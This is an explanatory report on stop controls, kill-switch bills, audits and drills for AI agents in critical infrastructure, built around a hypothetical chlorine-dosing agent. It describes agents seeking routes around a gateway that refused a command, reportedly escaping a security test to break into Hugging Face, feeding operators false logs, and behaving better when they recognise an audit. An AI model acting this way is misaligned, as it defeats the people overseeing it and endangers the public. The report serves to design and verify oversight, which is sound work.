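All the high-risk duties depend on whether the agent is a "safety component". The 2024 Act defined this as a component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. The 2026 amendments narrowed the first part of this definition. Orrick explains that a component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance, optimisation, service efficiency or automation convenience no longer count, but a system still qualifies if its failure would endanger human health and safety.

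The dosing agent probably qualifies, because chlorine is added to kill microbes and choosing the dose therefore looks like a safety function. The utility could argue that the agent only optimises chlorine use within a range that engineers have already set as safe. But in the week of rain, a dose of 1.8 milligrams per litre is within that range and may still be too low.

The utility has a better argument. An explanatory recital in the 2024 Act describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's health but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". It gives water pressure monitoring as an example. On that reading, the second chlorine sensor and its relay are the safety component, and the dosing agent is part of the ordinary controls. It is also unclear whether a regulator should judge the agent's failure with the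 relay in place or without it. If the relay counts, a utility with good independent protection may owe fewer duties for its agent than one without it. That is defensible as policy, but it makes the classification hard to predict.

The work-order agent is probably outside the definition, because filing orders for leaking taps is about efficiency and most mistakes only cause delay. The word "solely" leaves some doubt. If the agent also schedules the calibration of chlorine sensors, a wrongly closed order could leave the plant without a working measurement, so the agent's purpose is partly related to safety. Restricting the agent's access to safety equipment is sensible anyway, and it strengthens the case that the agent is low-risk.

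The imaginary utility gave one agent both the dosing and the office work. Classification depends on the system and its intended purpose, so the dosing role could bring the office work under the same duties. Two separate agents would be easier to classify. The utility should assume that the duties apply to the dosing agent, because most of them overlap with what the plant needs to be safe, and rebuilding an agent after a regulator disagrees would cost more than complying from the start.

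### Duties in the United States

The electric grid has the most detailed American rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which become mandatory once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. They cover the bulk power system, meaning large power stations, high-voltage lines and their control centres, but exclude most local distribution. The standards do not treat AI separately. They classify equipment by its effect on the grid, and the central category is equipment whose loss or misuse would affect reliable operation within 15 minutes. Software that can send commands from a control centre probably falls into this category whether or not it contains a language model, while an agent that drafts reports on the office network does not.

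For the more important systems, the rules on access and logs include the following:

- **CIP-004:** operators authorise access according to need, review permissions at least every 15 months, and remove a departing employee's remote access within 24 hours.
- **CIP-005:** network traffic into the protected zone needs a documented reason, and operators block the rest. They must also be able to see when a vendor has an active remote connection, and to disable it.
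- **CIP-007:** systems log successful logins, failed logins and detected malicious code. Operators keep many of these logs for at least 90 days.

The vendor rule in CIP-005 comes closest to a stop control. It covers machine-to-machine connections as well as those made by people, so an operator must be able to cut off a supplier's hosted agent that connects to a control centre. No equivalent rule covers an agent that the operator itself runs inside the protected zone. The 24-hour limit for revoking access in CIP-004 suits someone who has resigned, but it is too slow for an agent that can do harm in 12 minutes.

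The required logs would also include little about what an agent does. If an agent with valid credentials logged in once in the morning and sent 96 commands during the day, the minimum record would be a single successful login. Many operators log far more, but an auditor checking only the minimum would have no reason to object to that record.

Water utilities have no equivalent federal cybersecurity standards. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to make states check cybersecurity when they inspect water systems, but it withdrew the policy after several states sued. A 2018 law requires utilities serving more than 3,300 people to assess the risks to their automated systems and prepare an emergency response plan, and to renew both every five years. The assessment should cover an agent that doses chlorine, but the law does not require a stop control for it.

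Drinking-water rules instead regulate the result. In plants that treat river or lake water, for example, the disinfectant entering the pipes must not stay below 0.2 milligrams per litre for more than four hours. The utility is responsible for meeting this limit whether a person, a conventional controller or an AI agent chose the dose. This gives the utility an incentive to keep control of an agent, but the rule mostly takes effect after something has gone wrong.

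Among state laws, Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 addresses the subject most directly. If an AI system controls a critical infrastructure facility in whole or in part, the deployer must develop a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as NIST's. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. The Act does not require a shutdown mechanism, although some summaries say it does, probably based on earlier drafts. The policy is required only after deployment, so a Montana utility could lawfully connect an agent before planning how to stop it.

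Right-to-compute measures are unlikely to impose stop duties, since they are mainly meant to limit how far a state can restrict computing. New Hampshire's legislators have considered one as a constitutional amendment.

### Who could order a stop

In the EU, national market surveillance authorities already have some power to order a stop. Under Article 79 of the AI Act, they can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that presents a risk, and restrict it themselves if the company does not act. They can give the company up to 15 working days, which suits a defective product better than an overdose in progress. Data Protection Report points out that enforcement also depends on member states having set up their authorities.

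The most developed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. It has not become law. It would apply to companies that operate a model, or a system containing one, whose development used more than $100 million of computing power; offer it to others, for example as a hosted service; and, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

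The bill would not bind a water utility that uses such a model, because the utility does not meet the second and third conditions. It might bind a large cloud company that sells access to the model, along with the developer. Who is covered could change, because the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have to update the definitions every year.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, suspend particular accounts and shut down the whole system. After a "covered incident", DHS could order them to do any of these, in proportion to the danger. Ignoring an order could cost $20 million a day.

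One type of covered incident requires at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The others, which have no such threshold, include concealing an action from a monitor, interfering with a shutdown instruction, and "loss of control", which covers a model that pursues an unintended goal, for example by acting against its operator's instructions in critical infrastructure. Suppose the utility's agent requests a dose of 2.5 milligrams per litre, the gateway refuses, and the agent looks for another route to the controller. That might count as loss of control even though the water never changed. In that case, a proportionate order would suspend the utility's account rather than shut down the model for everyone.

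The definition is harder to apply to the incident that prompted the bill. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* notes that Lieu and Moran introduced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The definition excludes anything that happens within "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. DHS could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. It would probably win that argument, but lawmakers could easily avoid the dispute by adding a sentence about escapes.

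Other federal bills are less detailed or have a different aim. Tom Kean, a Republican, introduced the AI Emergency Button Act on 24 September. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) places it among efforts to make developers of the most advanced models cut off access to them. Feldgoise and colleagues list Kean's bill and Senate bill 5417 among recent proposals to require kill switches, and note that some would also let officials order their use. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 15 September, would have NIST develop standards for controlling agents.

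California has moved in the same direction, and Governor Gavin Newsom has partly changed his mind. In 2024 he vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he signed Executive Order N-9-26, which gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend emergency shutoff mechanisms. The order did not itself require a shutoff (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

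The recommendations came out on 18 November, two days late. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes that AI companies develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and that officials be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system. Companies would also have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days. These changes need legislation, and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly.

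California's plan, like Lieu's bill, would place duties on AI developers, so a waterworks would not have to install anything. If its agent misbehaved, the waterworks would still depend on its own gateway, because a federal or state order would almost certainly come too late to prevent, for example, a chlorine overdose.

### Why cutting the electricity is a poor backstop

A government might also try to stop an AI system by cutting power to the data centre where it runs. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper, that no US authority could lawfully do this quickly. They treat cutting power as the last of six steps, after detection, voluntarily cutting off the network or credentials, shutting down the model, closing the facility, and forcing network companies to disconnect it.

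The central scenario is deliberately moderate, because officials might disregard the legal obstacles in a national catastrophe. A mid-sized firm licenses an advanced model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented space in a data centre. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and starts extracting payments. It supplies the firm with false logs. The model's developer cannot shut the agent down because the licence gives it no control over the adapted version, and nobody can revoke all of the agent's credentials because nobody has a full list of them.

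Cutting the power may still fail at that point. The authorities first have to find the right building, and because running a model takes far less computing power than training one, many more buildings could be hosting it. Data centres also have backup power, and Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which it kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. If the data centre's owner refuses to help, they think the realistic option is a court order, and courts take time. Cutting the power also won't help if the agent can copy itself elsewhere faster than officials can act.

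Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who decides to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. This is slightly unfair to Lieu's bill, which would make companies maintain the technical means to stop a system, confirm that they have carried out an order and submit to an audit. But the bill would do little in the Brown scenario. It would probably not cover the mid-sized firm, which is likely to earn less than $500 million from its agent. It would cover the developer, but the developer has no way to stop the agent.

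The orders in this scenario would go to data centre owners, network companies and electricity suppliers. A power company could therefore be both a victim of the agent and the party that has to disconnect it. Waterworks and hospitals would only be victims, and their defence is to shut the agent out of their own networks. They can do this without waiting for a court if they know which accounts to close.

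### The June withdrawal

Even without a kill-switch law, the US government has already made an AI company withdraw models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Commerce Department export controls made Anthropic's new models unavailable for a time. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, reports that the department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June and that they returned on 1 July.

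Customers who had built on those models lost access to them for 19 days, regardless of what their own agents had done. The models were new, so few operators are likely to have used them for anything critical. In a year or two, an order like this could affect many more plants.

A utility can lose access to a hosted model through a government order, but the supplier can also retire the model, raise the price, suffer an outage or close the utility's account over a suspected breach of terms. The utility's own stop controls cannot protect against these losses, because the utility does not control access to the model.

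### The argument over government stop powers

In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, one supporter of the bills notes that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models when something goes wrong. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network makes a commercial argument in the same release, saying that "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." Customers in sensitive industries may well prefer a developer that can prove it has control. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, lawmakers also cite OpenAI's escaped agents as evidence against relying on voluntary commitments. The record of that incident supports them, since OpenAI's staff let the test continue after an alert in June.

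*An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that the switch would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. The title is exaggerated, but this kind of criticism has a serious worry behind it. If thousands of hospitals, utilities and emergency services rely on one model, a single order could interrupt all of them at once. An intruder who took over the mechanism could do the same, and so could an official acting on bad information or for political reasons.

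Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* raises a more practical objection, that the triggers are poorly defined and the controls untested. The complaint about triggers fits California's outline better than Lieu's bill, which defines them at some length. The complaint about testing is reasonable, because the bill provides for an audit after an order, when it would be more useful to know beforehand whether the switch works.

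Lieu's bill partly addresses the concern about disruption. When writing its general rules, DHS would have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, as well as graduated steps such as slowing a model down or moving an operation to a backup or an earlier version. The bill has weaker safeguards against disruption for emergency orders. These must be proportionate to the incident, but the bill doesn't repeat the reference to infrastructure. The company must tell users about an order "to the extent practicable" while carrying it out, so a utility might learn of it when its agent stops responding. Only the company can appeal. It has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, DHS has five days to reply, and the stop remains in force throughout.

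The events of June weaken the case for having no law, because they showed that the government can already order a stop through export controls, which Congress did not write for AI emergencies. A statute with defined triggers, partial measures and a route to the courts could be safer for utilities than improvised powers, provided it replaced them. It would be better still if the statute required DHS to check for dependent infrastructure before issuing an order, and to notify those operators whenever the danger allowed a few hours' delay. If a model is actively attacking other systems, a few hours may be too long, and the utility would have to rely on its own preparation.

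### Planning to lose the model

McEachran advises organisations to plan for a shutdown. The water utility's plan starts with a list of everything that would stop working. Some items are easy to miss, because a maintenance system or alarm dashboard bought from another company may rely on the same hosted model without the utility knowing. The figures below are illustrative and assume a 19-day shutdown, as in June.

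| What the agent did | In the first hour | Over 19 days |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust the chlorine target | The last target expires within 20 minutes, and the supervisory system returns to an approved default | 1,824 missed reviews; staff check the dose six times a day instead, about 9.5 hours of work in total |
| Write 40 work orders a day | Technicians carry on with existing orders | 760 orders to write by hand, about 127 hours at ten minutes each |
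| Study sensor history and advise staff | Nothing changes in the plant | Staff have to look for slow trends themselves, and may miss some |

The dosing agent is dangerous while it is running, but the plant can stop it with fairly little disruption because a conventional controller can take over. The work-order agent looks harmless, but stopping it leaves a backlog that would take one person more than three working weeks to clear. If the utility has cut its office staff since introducing the agent, repairs will fall behind, and an unrepaired pump eventually becomes a safety problem too. The continuity plan therefore has to cover agents like this one, even though they need little attention in the stop plan.

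Falling back on another supplier's model amounts to deploying a new agent, because the model may use its tools and respond to refusals differently. The utility should test a second model in advance and limit it to giving advice until it has a track record at the plant. If both suppliers are American, the same order could cover both. An open-weight model, which the utility can download and run on its own computers, cannot be withdrawn remotely, but it is likely to be less capable and the utility has to maintain it alone.

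If the government withdraws a model because of a dangerous flaw, a utility that keeps a similar copy running bypasses the protection. The utility should find out the reason for the order before switching to the copy, and leave dosing to the conventional controller in the meantime.

In its contract, the utility can ask for a continuous copy of its logs, notice of any suspension as soon as the law permits, and access to the previous version of the model. These terms help a little, but none will override a government order, so the utility still needs the fallback.

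A realistic drill cuts the connection to the supplier as well as the agent's access to the plant. If the utility uses the same hosted model to review logs, that review also stops, and any other agents it covered should lose their permission to act until it resumes. An hour-long drill would test the switch to the default chlorine target but would be too short to reveal the backlog of work orders, so one drill a year should last a full week.

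When the service comes back, the utility should apply the same conditions as for a restart after a stop. The agent's notes on the river will be nearly three weeks out of date, and the supplier may have changed the model in the meantime, so staff should also test the model again.

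## How compliance could be verified

Auditors cannot find an operator non-compliant with a recommendation that sets no threshold. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, for example, tell operators to "maintain comprehensive logs" and to "implement human control points throughout the agent workflow". One utility could record every command its agent sends, another could record only the agent's logins, and both could describe their logs as comprehensive. The standard from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency is a little easier to audit because it calls for defined metrics and has numbered criteria, so an auditor can at least cite the criterion that a system fails.

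### From recommendations to tests

The table turns eight of the six agencies' recommendations into requirements for the imaginary water utility's dosing agent. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Recommendation | Requirement | Evidence | Test | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow people to interrupt a task | Within 5 seconds of one person's order, the gateway refuses every command from the agent and its sub-agents | Stop panel and gateway logs | Order a stop at a random time while a script with the agent's identity sends a command every second | A command gets through after 5 seconds |
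| Keep comprehensive logs | Every agent command that reaches the dosing controller has a complete log entry | The log and a network tap's recording | Plant known commands, then match a week of both records | An entry is missing or incomplete |
| Give agents no write access to logs | Nothing on the agent's computer can change or delete a record | The log collector's permissions | From that computer, try to edit, delete and crowd out a marked record | The marked record changes or disappears |
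| Authorise each request | A withdrawn permission stops working at the next request | The policy decision point's log | Withdraw a permission and resend a request that it allowed a second earlier | The gateway forwards the request |
| Make agents prove that they run unmodified code | The gateway admits only computers running the approved software | Signed measurements from each computer | Change one program on a spare computer and connect it | The gateway admits it |
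| Check agents' reports against system logs | A gap of over 0.1 mg per litre between reported and actual dose raises an alert within 15 minutes | The alert log | Give the monitor a false report | No alert within 15 minutes |
| Limit privileges to the task | The agent can do only what a signed list allows | The list, and permissions exported from each system | Attempt actions outside the list, using a copy of the plant for the dangerous ones | Any attempt succeeds |
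| Require human approval for high-impact actions | Each dosing change needs an approval for that exact change | Approvals matched to commands | Send one change with no approval, one with an expired approval and one with an approval for a different dose | The gateway forwards any of them |

A limit of five seconds suits this plant, but a plant with a larger tank could allow minutes, so agencies writing for every industry could hardly have set a single figure. However, they could have told each operator to calculate its process safety time, derive a limit from it and test against that limit. An auditor would then check both the calculation and the test result.

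Fixed tests also give operators an incentive to protect only what is tested. The utility might make its gateway reliably refuse dosing commands but leave the maintenance system unprotected, because no test in the table covers work orders. Auditors should therefore keep some tests secret and vary the others. An agent could also pass all eight tests and still hold the chlorine target at 1.8 through a week of heavy rain, because the tests check the controls around the agent and provide little evidence about the quality of its decisions.

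### What each method of checking proves

The table ranks the ways auditors can check a control, roughly from weakest to strongest, by how much of the working system each one tests.

| Method | What a good result proves | How the control could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A named person has taken responsibility for a statement | The statement is wrong |
| Document review | The operator has designed a control and assigned people to it | Nobody built it as designed |
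| Configuration inspection | The settings were right on the day | Someone changes them later, or another route avoids them |
| Cryptographic proof of the running software | A computer started the approved programs | The approved programs have a flaw |
| Unannounced stop drill | The equipment and the people on shift stopped the agent on that occasion | The emergency differs from the drill |
| Red-teaming, in which testers attack a control as an adversary would | Skilled people failed to defeat it in the time they had | A better attacker succeeds |
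| Continuous outside monitoring | The control has worked whenever the plant needed it, as far as the instruments show | Harm occurs where there is no instrument |

Document reviews and signed declarations are weaker methods than drills, but they are still worth using first. An hour spent reading the documents may show that nobody has defined a safe state, in which case a drill would be premature. A false declaration to a regulator can be an offence, so a manager has a reason to check whether the control works before signing.

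NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that both people and AI systems red-team control measures before deployment. They would use AI systems only where actions outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems, and they list the red-teaming of critical systems as future work. This restriction is sensible because the tests that agents escaped in summer 2026 were security tests. At the waterworks, people could attack the real gateway under agreed limits, while AI agents attacked only a copy.

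An outside company or regulator could monitor the plant continuously through a one-way feed from the network tap and the safety system's chlorine sensor. It would see an overdose on the day it happened, whereas a yearly audit might find it months later. However, this is expensive, and the monitoring company becomes another place where a thief could steal details of the plant.

### How a computer proves what it is running

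The cryptographic proof in the tables is called remote attestation. It depends on a security chip in the computer, and usually works as follows:

1. As the computer starts, each program calculates a hash of the next one before running it, and sends the hash to the chip.
2. The chip combines each new hash with the value it already holds, much as a hash chain does. Software can add to this value but cannot set it back without restarting the computer.
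3. The auditor's computer sends a fresh random number. The chip signs this number together with its current value, using a private key that never leaves the chip.
4. The auditor checks the signature and compares the value with the one that the approved programs should produce.

If an intruder has replaced any program in the sequence, the value will not match.

Attestation checks programs as they are loaded, so it can miss an attack that later alters a program in memory. Every legitimate update also changes the expected value. Unless suppliers publish the new value with each release, staff will see so many false alarms that they start ignoring mismatches.

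The six agencies want agents themselves to prove that they are running unmodified code, which is called attestation. This is difficult for a rented model, because it runs on the supplier's computers and the utility depends on the supplier to offer such a proof. Even a perfect proof would establish only which model is running, and the model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its memory and whatever it has just read. Attestation is more useful for the gateway, the policy decision point and the log collector, because they follow fixed rules. An auditor who knows which program and rules they run can predict much more of what they will do.

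### Testing whether a log is complete

Hash chains reveal edited records, but not actions that nobody recorded. An auditor can look for such gaps by planting test actions. The auditor arranges for, say, 60 harmless commands, such as raising a water plant's chlorine target by 0.01 milligrams per litre and lowering it again, to be sent at random times and by every route the agent could use, including sub-agents and scheduled scripts. The staff who maintain the log do not know about the commands. A week later, the auditor checks whether all 60 are in the log.

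If the log missed 5% of actions at random, all 60 actions would appear in it less than one time in twenty. Finding all 60 is therefore good evidence that the log misses fewer than 5% of such actions, but not that it records actions taken by routes the auditor did not use.

One precedent from ordinary computer security is "Testing of Monitoring Tools and Mechanisms", a control in NIST's catalogue of security controls, which Open Security Architecture reproduces. But NIST leaves the control out of even its high-security baseline, so many organisations never adopt it.

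Reconciliation, which means matching two records made independently, can find gaps in real activity as well. Suppose that in one week the gateway's log contains 212 dosing commands, while the network tap on the controller's side recorded 215. Software pairs commands that have the same value and occur within two seconds of each other, and it finds 211 pairs. The leftovers are what the auditor needs to examine:

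- **One command appears only in the log.** It may have got lost on the way to the controller, or someone may have invented the entry.
- **Three commands appear only in the tap's recording, and match an operator's session at the control screen.** These are legitimate, because the operator's commands do not pass through the agent's gateway.
- **One command appears only in the tap's recording and matches nothing.** Something other than the gateway or the staff has changed the dose, and the utility should treat this as an incident until it finds the cause.

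The weight of the chlorine storage tank provides another record of dosing. At 2 kilograms an hour, the plant should use 1,440 kilograms in 30 days. If the tank's weight, corrected for deliveries, shows that 1,560 kilograms have gone, the utility must explain the extra 120. The agent cannot alter the scale or the supplier's delivery notes. But six minutes of dosing at 10 milligrams per litre uses only 0.8 kilograms more than normal, and a 1% error in the scale would mask a discrepancy of 14 kilograms. Weighing the tank can therefore reveal a discrepancy that builds up slowly, but short overdoses show up only in the chlorine readings.

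The same approach works for office tasks. If the agent has closed 40 work orders, an auditor can compare them with technicians' timesheets and records of parts taken from the store. If a closed order matches neither, the auditor should inspect the pump to check whether the work was done.

### How much a run of clean drills shows

Suppose a stop fails with probability p each time someone uses it, independently of the other times. It will then work in all of n drills with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n drills without a failure:

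p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean drills | Failure rate supported with 95% confidence | Time needed at one drill a month |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Below 23% | 1 year |
| 29 | Below 10% | 2 years 5 months |
| 299 | Below 1% | About 25 years |
| 2,995 | Below 0.1% | About 250 years |

A stop control that fails one time in five could still pass every monthly drill for a year. Showing with 95% confidence that it meets safety integrity level 2, which allows fewer than one failure per 100 demands, would take 299 drills without a failure.

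Automation makes this many tests feasible. In about a minute, a script can feed the gateway a false high-chlorine signal, check that it refuses the agent's next command and restore access. The script could finish 299 tests in five hours, but the utility should spread them over several weeks. Tests run on one quiet night would miss a fault that appears only when the network is busy. Nobody can run people through a realistic drill 299 times, so in practice a utility can show a failure rate below 1% only for stops that do not require a person to act.

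If one drill in the series fails, the utility needs 46 drills instead of 29 to support a failure rate below 10%. It must also report every drill. A stop that fails one time in ten has only about a 5% chance of passing 29 drills in a row at the first attempt, but an operator that starts a new series after each failure will eventually succeed. The operator should therefore give an outsider its plan in advance, including the number of drills and what counts as a failure. A stop that works after 7 minutes when the limit is 6 is a failure.

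Drills that test people should be unannounced and include night shifts. If staff know the alarm will sound at 10 a.m. on Tuesday, they may check a reading and make a decision in one minute instead of the usual four.

### Proof tests and hidden faults

A stop control may sit idle for months and can break without anyone noticing. For example, a relay might corrode, or an expired security certificate might prevent the stop panel from reaching the gateway. Process engineers look for such faults with proof tests, which are periodic live tests of a safety function.

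Let λ be the rate at which hidden faults occur, per year, and T the time between tests, in years. Just after a successful test, the control works. After a time t, the probability that a hidden fault has disabled it is about λt, which reaches λT just before the next test. The average over the whole interval is therefore

average failure probability ≈ λT/2.

If a hidden fault occurs once in ten years on average, λ is 0.1 per year. Yearly tests then give an average failure probability of 5%, and monthly tests about 0.4%. To get below 1%, the utility has to test at least once every ten weeks.

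The formula applies only if each test finds every fault and staff repair it at once. Suppose staff press the stop button each month and check that the screen shows "stopped", but not that the gateway refuses a command. If this misses a tenth of the possible faults, and those faults stay hidden until the utility replaces the equipment after ten years, they alone contribute about 5%, which makes these monthly tests no better than thorough yearly ones.

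λ is also hard to estimate. Makers of relays and valves have decades of failure records, but gateways for AI agents are new. Even if no hidden faults were found, one gateway would have to run for about 30 years to show with 95% confidence that λ is below 0.1. Thirty utilities using the same gateway could gather that evidence in one year by pooling their results, as long as a single software bug could not disable all thirty at once.

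### When earlier results stop counting

Both calculations treat failure as random and assume that the system stays the same. These assumptions suit a relay better than an AI agent.

An update to the model can invalidate every earlier test of how the agent responds to a stop request. Tests of the gateway block mostly remain valid, although the new model might find a route around the gateway that the old one did not find.

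Configuration drift is the accumulation of small changes that nobody reviews together. An engineer might open a temporary connection from the agent's computer to the dosing controller for maintenance, then forget to close it. Every drill at the gateway would still succeed, even though the agent could bypass the gateway. Comparing live settings with the approved ones each day is a better way to find such changes than running more drills.

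Deliberate behaviour violates the assumptions behind these figures most seriously. Corrosion occurs regardless of the test schedule, but an intruder may disable a stop the day after its monthly test and attack that night. The stop is then certain to fail, even though its average failure probability is 0.4%. Similarly, 299 clean drill results would be uninformative if the agent recognised drills and cooperated only in those. Random test dates help, as does a signal that the stop panel and the gateway exchange every minute, with an alarm if the signal is lost. Beyond these measures, the utility has to rely on red-teaming and the separate safety system.

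Some events should trigger a retest without waiting for the next scheduled one:

- **A new model, or changes to the agent's instructions, tools or memory:** repeat the tests of its behaviour and permissions.
- **Changes to the gateway, its rules or the network:** repeat the stop tests, and start the count of clean drills again from zero.
- **A new pump, tank or sensor:** recalculate the process safety time before repeating the drills.
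- **New shift staff or procedures:** repeat the unannounced drills.
- **A control incident, a near-miss, a failed drill or an unexplained command:** suspend the permission involved until the retest succeeds.

### Who does the checking

The choice of who carries out a test can matter as much as the test itself. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* argues that an AI company should not certify its own account of an incident as final. It says an independent evaluator needs secure access to the evidence, the expertise to challenge interpretations of it, and enough authority to recommend safeguards or refer the matter to others. Existing arrangements each lack at least one of these.

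Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems for critical infrastructure assess their own compliance. The European Commission's *Article 43* has them follow a procedure called internal control, which does not involve a notified body (an outside organisation that a government has approved to assess products). The rule covers points 2 to 8 of the Act's list of high-risk uses, and critical infrastructure is point 2. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) rewrote the article's paragraph on regulated products but did not change the paragraph containing this rule.

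Under internal control, the provider verifies its own quality management system, examines the technical documentation, and checks that its design process matches that documentation, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. None of these steps is a live stop drill. Article 9 of the Act does require testing against predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds. This is close to what is needed for the drill statistics, but the provider chooses the thresholds. A utility that builds its own agent could therefore set the pass mark, run the test and judge the result.

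National authorities can investigate a system after it is in use, and the 2026 amendments leave supervision of AI systems in critical infrastructure with them instead of transferring it to the EU's AI Office. The provider must repeat its assessment after a substantial modification, unless the system continues to learn and the provider planned and documented the change in advance. The European Commission may later extend outside assessment to these systems, after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Few organisations could assess both an AI agent and a waterworks, so self-assessment may have been the only workable choice at first.

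American grid operators face tougher audits. Regional organisations working under NERC, the grid-reliability body, audit the most important operators at least every three years. They can demand documents, interview staff and visit sites. The audited company does not choose its auditors, and electricity customers pay for them through a general charge. But operators usually get about three months' notice, which gives them time to fix problems beforehand. Operators must also test their incident response plans at least every 15 months. A tabletop exercise, in which staff only talk through a scenario, is enough, so an operator could pass its audits for years without ever cutting off a running agent.

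The voluntary practices published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026 advise organisations to run drills and to work with independent external auditors and evaluators. Because the practices are voluntary, each organisation decides whom to hire and what to show them. Johnson reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI depend too heavily on a few little-known non-profits and private research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, when more established security firms are available. The criticism is fair for a waterworks, where an auditor needs to understand pumps and networks. But a conventional security firm may know little about how a model behaves after a refusal, so a utility probably needs people from both fields.

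The cost of auditing can also make auditors less independent. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 in AI model credits, which OpenAI provided free, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The free credits do not show that the findings were biased, but an auditor that cannot afford its own tools depends on the company it is investigating. METR also used a model from the same family that took part in the attack, which might share the blind spots of the model it was examining.

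California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for designating auditors as "independent verification organizations". The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the agency to consider whether applicants have enough technical staff and are free from control by the company they assess. Verifiers may charge that company market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. The agency must also create procedures for suspending or removing verifiers for reasons including misleading reports and poor cybersecurity.

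A related law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and then bars unregistered people from selling or conducting the audits the law covers, according to CalMatters. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists California as the third state with an independent-verification law, after Connecticut and Virginia.

SB 813 does not require anyone to hire a verifier. An operator might do so anyway, because a court can consider an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the lack of a requirement but called a state framework for verifiers premature. Designating verifiers before anyone has agreed on the tests could produce certificates that look credible but mean different things. But someone has to develop the tests, and SB 813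 sets up working groups of engineers and safety experts to help identify standards.

Another option is to place auditors inside the company. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), the state was considering in September whether to embed independent third parties in leading AI companies. Embedded auditors see much more than visiting auditors do, but after years of working in a company's offices they may come to share its outlook.

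Bank supervision offers a model for verification by examiners with legal authority. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, has given its examiners a framework for AI agents. One of its six pillars, assurance, covers evidence that controls "continue to operate effectively". The framework also advises judging an agent more by the consequences of failure than by its technical sophistication, so a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced one that only drafts text. By the same reasoning, a simple agent that controls chemical dosing would be riskier than an advanced one that writes reports. However, the framework is illustrative, and examiners must still judge what evidence is sufficient.

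| Checker | Access | Independence | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider assessing itself under the EU Act | Complete | None | Knows the agent, but perhaps not the plant |
| Grid-security auditors | Documents, staff and sites, by right | Strong | Know control centres; the rules they apply do not mention AI |
| Outside auditors under the US practices | Whatever the company agrees to | The company chooses them | Varies; some know models better than plants |
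| California's verifiers | Depends on their contract | Rules on conflicts, but the client chooses | The state has yet to set the criteria |
| Bank examiners | Broad, by right | Strong | Know banks, not physical plants |

For a waterworks, a good compromise would be for a regulator to choose the auditors and charge the utility a fixed fee. The audit team would include a process safety engineer and someone who tests AI agents. No regulator does this for American water utilities, so for now a utility that wants a credible audit has to arrange one itself. It could let its insurer or a neighbouring utility pick the drill dates, which costs little and prevents the easiest form of cheating, choosing convenient dates.

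### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that recognises it is being audited may behave better than it does in normal operation. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that gaps in current methods can make it "nearly impossible" to validate agents' security reliably.

An agent may behave differently if it suspects a test, so the best approach is to test the enforcement layer, meaning the gateway, the policy decision point and the safety system. These components run the same checks in a drill as in an emergency, whatever the agent suspects. The auditor can also replace the agent with a script to send commands that a cautious model would decline to write.

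This reply covers only what the enforcement layer controls. The auditor has to observe the agent itself to learn how it chooses among permitted actions, such as whether it would save chlorine during heavy rain. The agencies suggest varying the timing of evaluations and the presence of other agents, which makes tests harder for the agent to recognise, though it may still recognise them.

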